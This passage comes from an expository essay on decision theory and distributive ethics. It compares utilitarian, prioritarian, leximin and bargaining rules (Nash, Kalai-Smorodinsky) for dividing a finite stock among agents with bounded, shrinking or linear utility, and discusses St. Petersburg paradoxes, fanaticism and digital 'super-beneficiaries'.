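In every case but the linear one, Ana gets her unit because Cal's hundredth unit is no longer worth more than her first. Errors in the weights also do less harm. In Critch's cake example, half the cake is worth 20 and the whole cake is worth 30, so if Alice and Bob agree about the facts, an equal split remains best until one of them has more than twice the other's weight. Utilitarians have long used shrinking gains to explain why their rule favours sharing money fairly evenly. That argument is sound for people with similar needs, but the rule does not protect them against a claimant whose gains do not shrink.

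### Utility monsters

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose, so utilitarian theory seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, which gives some reason to distrust intuitions about the case. But he thought that a sufficiently large population, which is not hard to imagine, could raise the same problem.

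Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the utility monster real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways one could arise. The first is rapid copying of minds, and another is needing fewer resources to live, since a digital mind would not need food or housing and would not fall ill. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

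Speed is a third route. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a human, and experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect speed to increase nearly in proportion to hardware at first, with returns falling only as speeds approach the limits of technology. While returns remain nearly proportional, a mind that values more experience would have a goal very much like Cal's.

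Two of the routes concern pleasure. Humans evolved boredom, tolerance and satiety, which limit their enjoyment, and designers could leave these out. More speculatively, they could build minds capable of pleasures more intense than any human's. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within moments, but no single meal could gain it nearly as many. Evolution therefore favoured agony more strongly than equally intense pleasure, a bias that designers would not have to reproduce.

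If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind could have wants that take very few resources to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Like Ana, such a mind would have no use for the other 99 units, so these minds would be serious rivals only in enormous numbers. Even one mind with extremely strong wants would be a serious rival, but calling its wants stronger than a human's requires a common scale. On theories that value knowledge, friendship or achievement for their own sake, digital minds could have these to superhuman degrees. Finally, either smaller or larger minds would be more efficient than human-sized ones, unless well-being per unit of resources happens to peak at the size of a human brain, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

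These routes rest on different theories of well-being, so the case does not depend on any one theory being right. They all require that a digital mind's interests matter for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and a reader who rejects that assumption has much less reason to worry about utility monsters. They conclude that, for a simple utilitarian who accepts the assumption, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should hand over all their resources to them and let humanity perish if it is of no further use.

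A utilitarian could accept even this. The super-beneficiaries' lives would be as real as anyone's, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that doctrines reserving resources for one's own kind have a long record of justifying oppression. A less drastic reply is that a real monster's gains would probably shrink eventually, leaving something for others, as in the table. But a population of such minds could keep its gains from shrinking by adding members, so this may only delay the result. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. They think that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty, because a state that paid every resident an equal basic income could run out of money if digital minds qualified and multiplied quickly.

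### Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss

Many philosophers find John Rawls's objection the deepest, and it does not depend on utility monsters. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend to a whole society a way of reasoning that suits one person. Someone who endures a painful operation to gain ten healthy years is compensated, because the same person has the pain and the years, but nobody compensates Ana when she loses her unit so that Cal can gain 10. Only Cal benefits from the total of 1,000. Nozick similarly objected that no larger social being experiences the sum.

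Harsanyi's second theorem can serve as a reply. He asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being each member of society. With the three utilities as they stand, this person's expected utility is 1,000/3, or about 333, if Cal gets everything, and 991/3, or about 330, if one unit is reserved for Ana. A self-interested chooser who maximises expected utility would therefore leave Ana with nothing, and Ana could be told that she would have chosen the same. Rawls thought that people in that position would instead protect themselves against the worst outcome. Critics can also answer that the real Ana never took the gamble, and that treating three people's lives as three possible outcomes for one chooser assumes what is in dispute.

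Utilitarians can fairly point out that giving Ana her unit lowers Cal's utility by 10, and nobody compensates him. Every division of a scarce stock leaves someone with less than they might have had, so the objection needs a reason why Ana may refuse her uncompensated loss when Cal may not refuse his. One possible reason is that she would be left with nothing, while he would still have 99 units. That reason depends on how well off each would be, whereas comparing sums takes account only of the sizes of the gains and losses. It also provides principled grounds for doubting Harsanyi's second premise, which applies to society a standard of consistency designed for a single chooser.

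## What goes wrong when utility has no upper limit

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both agents and society follow expected utility. That assumption causes trouble for an agent such as Ben, whose utility is x, even before anyone combines his goal with Ana's or Cal's. If lotteries can give out any amount of the resource, he will value some of them more than any prize they could give him.

### A lottery better than anything it can pay

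Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and Ben receives 2^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. He has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible result adds 2^-n × 2^n = 1 to his expected utility, and there are infinitely many possible results, so his expected utility is infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the puzzle in 1713. Philosophers call such a lottery a St. Petersburg prospect.

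The conclusion does not depend on adding up an endless series. A shortened game that pays only if heads comes within the first n tosses is worth n units to Ben. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n units, whatever n is. If Ben owned 10^20 stars, he should give them all up for one play. He would then have a 75 per cent chance of getting four stars or fewer, and about one chance in 7 × 10^19 of getting back at least as many as he gave up.

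Shrinking gains protect an agent against only some versions of the game. An agent with utility log(1+x) values the original game at about 4.3 units. But if the prizes are 2^(2^n) units (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), that agent's expected utility is infinite too. Only a ceiling on utility, like Ana's, protects an agent against every version.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that the game has no fair price for someone like Ben, not even an infinite one. Any prize worth a finite number of units is worth less than the game, and any prize better than every finite number of units is worth more, because the game always pays a finite number.

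Preferences with no upper limit can also lead to foreseeable losses. Suppose Ben holds a ticket for one play, and a stranger offers him 100 units to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game. The journey to make the swap costs only 50 units, so he sets out. On arrival he learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 units. His own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to him than 116 units, so he keeps it and goes home 50 units poorer. He would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so he could have foreseen the loss. In a variant, he pays 50 units to avoid learning how his own ticket turned out.

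### Which assumptions conflict

A contradiction arises even without utility numbers or infinite sums. It needs three assumptions:

1. Willingness to take risks: there is an endless series of prizes, each so much better than the last that a half chance of it, with nothing otherwise, is better than the last prize for certain.
2. Dominance: replacing every possible result of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many possible results.
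3. Consistency: no lottery is better than itself.

For Ben, prizes of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on satisfy the first assumption, because half of each prize is more than the one before. Suppose a lottery gives him nothing with probability 1/2, 1 unit with probability 1/4, 3 units with probability 1/8, 9 units with probability 1/16, and so on. Every result improves if it is replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize. Nothing becomes a toss between nothing and 1 unit, 1 unit becomes a toss between nothing and 3, 3 units become a toss between nothing and 9, and so on. By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one.

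But the new lottery gives 1 unit with probability 1/4 (half of 1/2), 3 units with probability 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on for every prize. The chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. These are the probabilities we started with, so the lottery is better than itself.

Ben could escape by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable, which means rejecting dominance for them. He would then not care whether he had one chance in two of playing the St. Petersburg game or one in a million. This escape is harder to accept for a goal that can also suffer losses of any size, such as the goal of creating happy lives and preventing miserable ones. Consider this lottery, in which the pattern continues for ever:

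| Result | +1 | −2 | +7 | −14 | +31 | −62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |

If we pair the lottery's results from the left, the first pair averages 0 because +1 is twice as likely as −2, and every later pair also averages 0. The lottery is therefore a mixture of gambles that are each exactly as good as no change. If we instead leave +1 by itself and pair −2 with +7, −14 with +31, and so on, each pair averages 1. The same lottery is therefore also a mixture of gambles that are each exactly as good as a gain of 1.

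A weak form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. Under it, a mixture of gambles that are each no better than X is no better than X, and a mixture of gambles that are each at least as good as X is at least as good as X. The first rule implies that the lottery is no better than a gain of 0, and the second implies that it is at least as good as a gain of 1. By transitivity, a gain of 0 is then at least as good as a gain of 1, which is false.

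Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to give up the willingness to take risks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each trade multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1 per cent. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living at all is below one in 10^21. Any theory must therefore be timid, refusing some trade of this kind however large the gain; be reckless, preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize to any sure good; or reject transitivity.

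Reckless theories have a St. Petersburg problem even if they do not use expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas construct a lottery that such a theory ranks above each of the lottery's own outcomes. This ranking conflicts with the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The construction assumes only transitivity and that one lottery is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

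Russell and Isaacs reach a similar conflict from the sure-thing principle, which is standard in decision theory. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to a question, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better given some answer. Ben violates this when the question has infinitely many answers, because he prefers the second ticket given any result for the first, and vice versa.

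These contradictions don't arise when every lottery has finitely many outcomes. But Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite principle, such as avoiding foreseeable losses, apply equally to the infinite one. Even ordinary situations can have infinitely many possible outcomes, as when someone is about to look out of a window.

### Adding up agents with unbounded utility

If a policy leaves Ben with a St. Petersburg prospect, the expected sum of all three utilities is infinite whether or not Ana gets her unit, and whether Cal gets 100 units or none. The sum is still infinite if Ben has a tiny weight or only a small chance of playing, because a millionth of an infinite quantity is infinite. If another agent faced losses of the same kind, the sum would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

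When Ben's winnings depend on the same coin tosses under two policies, the decision-maker can repair part of this damage by comparing the policies toss by toss. Ben's winnings then cancel out, and a policy that also gives Ana her unit is better by 1. But *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell, 2020) gives an example in which this method conflicts with the agents' own preferences.

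Suppose Ben and Cal each get one point of utility per unit. In the first prospect, a single series of coin tosses determines what both receive. In the second, an extra toss determines which of them receives only 2 units, and the other receives twice the first prospect's prize.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Total in the first prospect | Total in the second prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
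| 2 | 1/4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |

In both prospects, Ben and Cal each have a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. Each is indifferent between the prospects, so by Harsanyi's third premise the prospects are equally good. Yet the total is always 2 units higher in the second. This could not happen if Ben and Cal had finite expected utilities, because the expected total would then be the sum of their expected utilities, which is the same in both prospects.

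Goodsell's main result assumes only that a population could be of any size, not that any individual's welfare is unlimited. In the example, God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2^n happy people there, and the decision-maker must set one of the buttons to create 2^n happy people on Jupiter. Choosing red guarantees 2^n people in total, while choosing blue gives a half chance of twice as many and a half chance of none. Every possible person has the same chance of existing either way. But choosing red gives two people with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, and so on, whereas choosing blue gives nobody with probability 1/2 and otherwise the same numbers with the same probabilities. Red is therefore better, even though it isn't better for any possible person.

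Some arguments for adding up welfare use another principle, separability, which holds that people whom a choice cannot affect are irrelevant to it. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, explains how separability can also fail. Suppose that Earth and a distant planet each face a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives. Reducing every prize by one life makes each game worse, so by separability it makes the pair worse. But if the coin flips in the two games are suitably correlated, the two reduced games together produce exactly as many lives as the two originals, however the coins land.

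The principles that support adding up welfare lead to contradictions when they extend to unbounded prospects. Kosonen notes that utilitarians can remove this contradiction by limiting separability to cases where distant events are statistically independent of the choice. They can instead limit their principles to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but then they need to explain why respect for each person's prospects should depend on how many outcomes are possible. Many people who give extra weight to the worse off face the same difficulty, because they also accept that two prospects are equally good if they are identical for every possible person.

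### Whether a finite stock removes the problem

Nobody can give Ben 2^100 stars if only 10^20 exist. If the game gives him the whole stock whenever the prize would exceed it, one play is worth about 67 stars to him. With a stock of 100 units, it is worth 7.6 units. Any lottery over a stock of known size has a finite expected utility for all three agents, so these contradictions do not affect how to divide a known 100 units.

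The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a similar reply in 1965, writing that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar who pretends to have an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, answers that the expected value can be infinite even if the bank might not pay. If the chance that it pays a prize of 2^n falls in proportion to 1/n, the expected value is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The expected value is finite if the chance falls in proportion to 1/n², but Jeffrey gave no reason to expect it to fall that fast.

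The same is true of uncertainty about the size of the stock. Suppose the stock is at least 10^20 stars and an agent will receive all of it. The table shows five ways the chance that the stock exceeds s times this minimum might fall as s grows.

| Chance of more than s times the minimum | Chance when s is a million | Expected stock, in stars | Expected utility of a logarithmic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
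| e^(1−s) | practically zero | 2 × 10^20 | finite |
| 1/s² | 10^-12 | 2 × 10^20 | finite |
| 1/s^1.1 | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^21 | finite |
| 1/s | 10^-6 | infinite | finite |
| 1/(1 + log s) | 0.07 | infinite | infinite |

The first distribution is thin-tailed, which means the chance of extreme values falls at least exponentially. The other four are thick-tailed, but only the last two give a linear agent an infinite expected utility. Being certain of a bound is therefore enough to keep the expectation finite, but it isn't necessary, because a steep enough fall in probability does the same.

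Nobody could tell the third distribution from the fourth by observation, because they differ only fourfold even at a million times the minimum. A decision-maker who is 99 per cent confident in 1/s² but gives 1 per cent to 1/s still has an infinite expectation. A preference for simple hypotheses does not guarantee that probabilities fall steeply either, because a few symbols can describe an enormous number.

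Cosmological evidence makes a very large stock of resources unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Even a firm limit on matter might not limit utility, because Ord leaves open the possibility that finite energy could support infinite computation.

A finite expectation can still depend heavily on very unlikely outcomes. In the third row of the table, a quarter of the expected stock comes from cases with a combined chance of one in four million.

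### What each way out costs

Bounded utility removes all these contradictions, but it means that large numbers eventually stop mattering. Goodsell imagines a coin toss in which the world contains one person if the coin lands heads and a great many if it lands tails. The first option gives the lone person a chocolate bar on heads and saves n people on tails. The second gives no chocolate but saves 100n people on tails. If saving n people already brings utility close enough to its limit, the chocolate makes the first option better, which Goodsell finds ridiculous. Beckstead and Thomas add that if events in remote galaxies have already brought total value close to the limit, helping people here could be almost worthless.

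Russell and Isaacs show that consistency does not require a ceiling on utility. An agent can consistently rank one good as infinitely better than another, as long as there is no endless series of ever greater goods. This exception does not cover Ben, whose goal rises without limit on a single scale. But Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether to condemn preferences like his, because someone who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently longer life seems perfectly coherent to them.

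A decision-maker can limit how much each agent's utility counts without claiming that the agent's goal has a limit. Range normalisation does this when the stock has a known, fixed size, and it seems to be the remedy with the smallest drawbacks in that case. It cannot be used when the stock has no known maximum.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold also blocks the St. Petersburg game, but the results depend on how finely the outcomes are described. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different possible lives, each with a tiny probability, so the rule might ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the extremes of the whole distribution, except to break ties. But creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would still be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

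A less drastic response is to restrict which lotteries count. If each lottery has only finitely many outcomes, unbounded utilities are consistent with the standard axioms. This restriction is hard to justify if there is no largest possible size for the stock of resources. Some philosophers instead argue that people know a fair coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, so any prize that depends on such a run has a probability of zero. Goodsell rejects this argument and keeps lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. He develops theories that preserve most orthodox principles and proves them consistent, but he must accept that a lottery can be better than every one of its outcomes.

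Another approach relies only on stochastic dominance, which ranks one lottery above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that this captures most of the plausible advice of expected utility when there is enough background uncertainty. For example, neither saving one life for certain nor a 0.2 per cent chance of saving 999 dominates the other in isolation. But suppose that the number of lives elsewhere is 0 with probability 0.002 and each number from 1 to 998 with probability 0.001, and that the gamble succeeds exactly when the number is 0. When those lives are included, the only effect of choosing the gamble is to move a probability of 0.001 from a total of 1 to a total of 999, so the gamble dominates.

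A drawback of choosing by dominance is that a choice here can depend on uncertainty about a planet that nobody here can affect. And when neither option dominates the other, either is permissible, so the rule may not settle how to divide a stock of resources.

The remaining option is to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure finite good. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies it to disasters, where a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse than any given bad outcome. In Kosonen's example, a fanatic lets one person die for a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be upheld in full generality, and the devil's trades show how hard it is to find a point at which to stop trading. But Beckstead and Thomas prove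 that, given their first dominance principle and transitivity, a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite good.

A fanatic in charge of the 100 units would spend even the one that satisfies Ana on a scheme with one chance in 10^30 of success, if the prize were large enough. Anyone could claim all 100 units by promising a larger prize, unless the chance that the promise is true falls at least as fast as the prize grows.

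## Priority for the worst off and the bargaining solutions

Both the fanatic and the utilitarian would take away Ana's one unit, and neither considers how badly off that leaves her. Some rules from moral philosophy account for this by giving extra weight to whoever has least. Rules from bargaining theory instead select a division that all the agents could accept. The best-known of these bargaining rules is a special case of a formula that also covers the utilitarian rule and the rules that favour the worst off.

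### Making the worst-off as well off as possible

Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. He was concerned with shares of goods such as income and opportunity, but economists often apply the idea to utilities. This gives the maximin rule, which selects an allocation that makes the lowest utility as high as possible.

Maximin doesn't determine who gets most of the 100 units. Ana's utility cannot rise above 1, so the rule requires only that she and Ben get at least one unit each and Cal at least a tenth of one. The other 97.9 units could go to anyone or be wasted. Sen's refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by making the next worst-off agent as well off as possible, and so on up the ranking. After Ana has her unit, leximin raises the lower of Ben's and Cal's utilities until the two are equal. Ben gets 90 units and Cal,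 who gains more utility from each unit, gets 9, so both have a utility of 90.

These rules depend on who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of things like road space and electricity, explains what rules are possible when only this comparison is available. Under some standard conditions, including equal treatment of the agents, a rule can depend on only one position in the ranking, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off. The guide then adds an equity requirement that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse if it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. Only a rule based on the worst-off position meets this requirement.

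Even comparisons of who is worse off depend on a common scale. If Ben's and Cal's utility functions differed only in their units of measurement, there would be no reason to give Ben ten times as much of the resource as Cal. Ana's position is just as uncertain, because a utility of 1 makes her the worst off of the three even when she has everything she wants. If full satisfaction counted as 1,000 for her, she would reach the others' level with less than a tenth of a unit of the resource, and leximin would give her no more than that.

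Leximin also has a counterpart to the utility monster. It gives most of the stock to an agent who gains very little from each unit, whereas a utilitarian would give the stock to whoever gains the most per unit. Suppose a fourth agent, Dee, has utility x/1000, like a patient whose illness barely responds to treatment. Leximin gives Dee 99.8 of the 100 units, and all four agents end up with a utility of about 0.1.

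### Degrees of priority

Prioritarianism, a less extreme view that Parfit described in a 1991 lecture, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a smaller one to someone worse off. The view doesn't value equality for its own sake. Destroying 81 of Ben's 90 units would leave him with as many as Cal, but a prioritarian sees nothing good in that because it helps nobody.

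A common way to make the view precise is to choose the allocation that maximises the sum, over all agents, of

u^(1−r) / (1−r),

where u is an agent's utility and r, which is zero or more, is the degree of priority. At r = 1 the expression would divide by zero, so log u takes its place. A small gain in utility then counts in proportion to u^(−r). If Cal is twice as well off as Ben, the same gain counts half as much for Cal at r = 1 and a quarter as much at r = 2.

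Let x and y be Ben's and Cal's shares in the best division. One more unit would raise Ben's utility by 1, which counts for x^(−r), or Cal's by 10, which counts for 10 × (10y)^(−r). These two values must be equal, so y/x = 10^((1−r)/r). More generally, if each agent's utility is its share times a constant a, the shares are proportional to a^((1−r)/r).

| Degree of priority | Ana | Ben | Cal | Cal's share relative to Ben's | Total utility |
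|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 1,000 |
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 910 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 545.5 |
| r = 2 | 1 | 75.2 | 23.8 | 0.32 | 314 |
| r → ∞ (leximin) | 1 | 90 | 9 | 0.1 | 181 |

Cal's factor of ten has two opposite effects. It makes each unit more productive for him, but it also makes him better off, so further gains to him count for less. The first effect is stronger when r is below 1, and the second when r is above 1. When r is exactly 1, they cancel and the factor doesn't affect the division. Ana gets her whole unit as soon as r exceeds about a third.

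A decision-maker who can compare both levels and gains of utility can also use rules that mix the average with the position of the worst off, as Hall and colleagues describe. One such rule maximizes a weighted average of the mean utility and the lowest utility. With the 100 units, it gives Cal everything until the lowest utility has a weight of more than 6/7. The division then jumps to 1 unit each for Ana and Ben and 98 for Cal. Giving Ben more would not raise the lowest utility, because Ana's ceiling keeps it at 1. The power formula's division changes gradually as priority for the worst off increases, so the formula is safer when the right amount of priority is uncertain.

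But prioritarianism has trouble with risk. Suppose Ben can have either 30 units for certain or an even chance of 100 or nothing. He prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 50. But at r = 0.5 the certain 30 units count for 10.95 and the gamble for 10, so a prioritarian who maximises the expected value of the formula overrules him, even though nobody else is affected. Applying the formula to expected utilities avoids this, but then the result doesn't depend on who ends up badly off.

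The results also depend on where zero is set on each agent's utility scale. If Ben already owns 50 units and they count towards his utility, then at r = 1 he gets only 24.5 of the shared units and Cal gets 74.5.

### Nash's bargaining rule

At r = 1 the rule maximises a sum of logarithms, which is the same as maximising the product of the utilities. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) also arrived at a product, but he started by asking how much two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect to gain from a deal. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they fail to agree. The Nash rule selects the outcome with the largest product of gains over that point.

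Nash derived the rule from four conditions, one of which he built into the set-up:

1. Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for both.
2. Symmetry: if the feasible pairs of gains look the same from both sides, both gain equally.
3. Scale invariance: rescaling either person's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
4. Independence: if some options disappear but the selected outcome is still available, it remains the selected outcome.

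The proof that only one rule meets these conditions starts with the feasible point that has the largest product and rescales both utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible pairs therefore all fit inside a larger symmetric region in which no pair adds up to more than 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the rule to choose (1, 1) in that region. By independence, it must still choose (1, 1) when the infeasible pairs are removed.

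In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Under the rule, Bill exchanges a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56.

The same rule extends to three agents. If all three get nothing when they fail to agree, it gives Ana 1 unit and Ben and Cal 49.5 each. Replacing Cal's 10x with 1,000x multiplies every product by 100, so the same division still has the largest product. Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule would split the 99 units evenly between Ben and Cal, so this step doesn't require independence.

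Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced efficiency with the condition that agreeing leaves both people better off, and still derived Nash's rule. Nash also assumed that the feasible utilities have an upper limit. A known, finite stock guarantees this. If lotteries could offer unlimited prizes, the product that the rule maximizes would have no maximum.

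### The product without bargaining

The product can also be justified as a rule for a planner who cannot compare one agent's gains with another's. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) propose sharing resources such as fast traffic lanes through tokens that people spend when they are in a hurry and earn back when they wait. They recommend the product, or Nash welfare, as the goal. By their account, it is the only measure of social welfare that needs no comparison of gains between people, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two allocations only by how people fare in those two.

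Strictly speaking, the second condition has to be relaxed. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) state the theorem behind this claim in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*. They let the ranking depend on one more outcome, a fixed benchmark that nobody prefers to any feasible alternative. Hall and colleagues note that without a benchmark, the only rules that qualify are dictatorships, which follow only one agent's preferences.

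A benchmark makes it possible to measure proportional gains. If Ben has 50 units, Cal has 40 and the benchmark is nothing, moving one unit from Ben to Cal reduces Ben's gain by 2 per cent and increases Cal's by 2.5 per cent. The product of their gains rises, without anyone having to compare Ben's satisfaction with Cal's. Elokda and colleagues add that agents have no reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel in general, since multiplying all their reported values by the same factor doesn't change the outcome.

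This is a weakness if Cal's factor of ten is real, because the rule then forgoes much benefit. Elokda and colleagues concede that Nash welfare is unaffected by many fixed differences between people and often gives trivial results when a single resource is allocated only once. But it depends on differences within one agent's preferences. Suppose Ben values all stars alike, while Cal finds half of them three times as useful as the other half. The rule gives Cal the half he prefers and Ben the rest. Compared with an even share of each kind, Ben is no worse off and Cal is 50 per cent better off.

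### Equal fractions of the best outcome

Many critics of the Nash rule reject its independence condition. If Ben and Cal share 99 units without Ana, the rule still gives them 49.5 each even when Ben no longer has any use for more than that. Ben then has everything he could want, while Cal has half of the most he could get.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which also leads to a single rule for two people. According to Peitler, they keep Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replace independence with monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity means that Ben must not lose if new options raise the most he could get at every level of utility for Cal and Cal's best outcome stays the same.

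The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose the feasible gains for Cal and Ben are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries among these. The Nash rule selects 0.75 each. If (1, 0.7) also becomes feasible, then for any positive gain to Cal, Ben can now gain more than before. But the Nash rule now selects (1, 0.7), so Ben's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives every agent the same fraction of the gain from the disagreement point to that agent's best feasible outcome. In the case where Ben can use only 49.5 units, the fraction is two thirds, so Ben gets 33 units and Cal gets 66. When Ana, Ben and Cal share 100 units, their best outcomes take 1, 100 and 100 units. A fraction f of each uses 201f units, so f is 100/201, or just under half. Ben and Cal get about 49.75 units each, and Ana gets just under half of the single unit she needs.

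A bigger stock hardly helps Ana. With R units the fraction is R/(2R + 1), which is never more than a half, and with n agents who have linear goals it falls to about 1/n. If eight billion such agents shared 10^20 stars with Ana, she would get only an eight-billionth of the one star that would satisfy her. The rule cuts her share as if her goal were as hard to reach as Ben's and Cal's, whose best outcomes are incompatible with each other. This is a serious objection to using the rule for stocks of this size.

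The problem doesn't arise when Ben has only one rival. The table shows how many of the 10^20 stars the rival receives under each rule when the fallback for both is nothing.

| Rival's utility | Range normalisation | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 star | 1 star | just under 1 star |
| x/(1+x) | about 10 billion stars | about 10 billion stars | about 10 billion stars |
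| log(1+x) | 2.2 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| x | any share (a tie) | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

So all three rules give much the same division of a very large stock between two agents, unless both goals are linear or one agent's gains shrink as slowly as a logarithm's.

With three or more agents, equal fractions can also be wasteful. Suppose a telescope can point at either Ben's galaxy or Cal's, while Ana only wants it switched on. Tossing a coin gives Ben and Cal half of their best outcome each and Ana all of hers. Ana benefits from all the time the telescope is on, while Ben and Cal have to split it, so the three fractions are equal only if it is never switched on and everyone gets nothing. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, solved this by applying leximin to the fractions, which lets Ana have her best outcome. The philosopher David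 Gauthier similarly proposed maximising the smallest fraction that anyone gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* confirms that this matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule for two agents but can differ from it for more. Neither Imai's rule nor Gauthier's helps Ana in the 100-unit example, because any increase in her fraction would lower someone else's.

Peitler objects to both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules because they can rank a coin toss above each of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do. He suspects that people like the toss for reasons unrelated to the division. The loser may feel better for having had a chance, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it restrains a biased arbitrator. He asks whether anyone would still insist on the toss if an unbiased arbitrator made it in secret. Someone who thinks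 equal chances are fair in themselves could say yes. With a divisible stock, the decision-maker can avoid the toss by splitting the 99 units evenly.

### What happens without an agreement

Both bargaining rules start from the disagreement point, and changing it can matter more than changing the rule. Suppose that if talks fail, the agents scramble for the stock, and Ben gets 60 units, Cal gets 20, Ana gets nothing and the remaining 20 are lost. The Nash rule gives Ben 69.5 units, Cal 29.5 and Ana 1. If Ben were strong enough to seize 90 and leave Cal only 5, the rule would give Ben 92, Cal 7 and Ana 1, so Ben would gain 22.5 units without having to seize anything.

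Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He also objected that bargaining theory offers several solutions. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to meet both objections by having rational agents choose the disagreement points on moral grounds, as rights that equalise their bargaining power. Gauthier, who tried to base morality on agreements between self-interested people, also refused to count advantages gained by force or fraud. Both approaches rely on a moral judgement about what people are entitled to before bargaining starts, and bargaining theory does not supply that judgement.

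The case for taking power into account is practical. Ben has no reason to sign an agreement that gives him less than the 60 units he could get without it, and a scramble would destroy 20 units that everyone could have shared. If morality is a device for mutual advantage, the strong have to gain from it too. Some evidence also suggests that actual bargaining leads to Nash's division. Elokda and colleagues cite the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of two people taking turns to make offers, in which the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the delay between offers shrinks.

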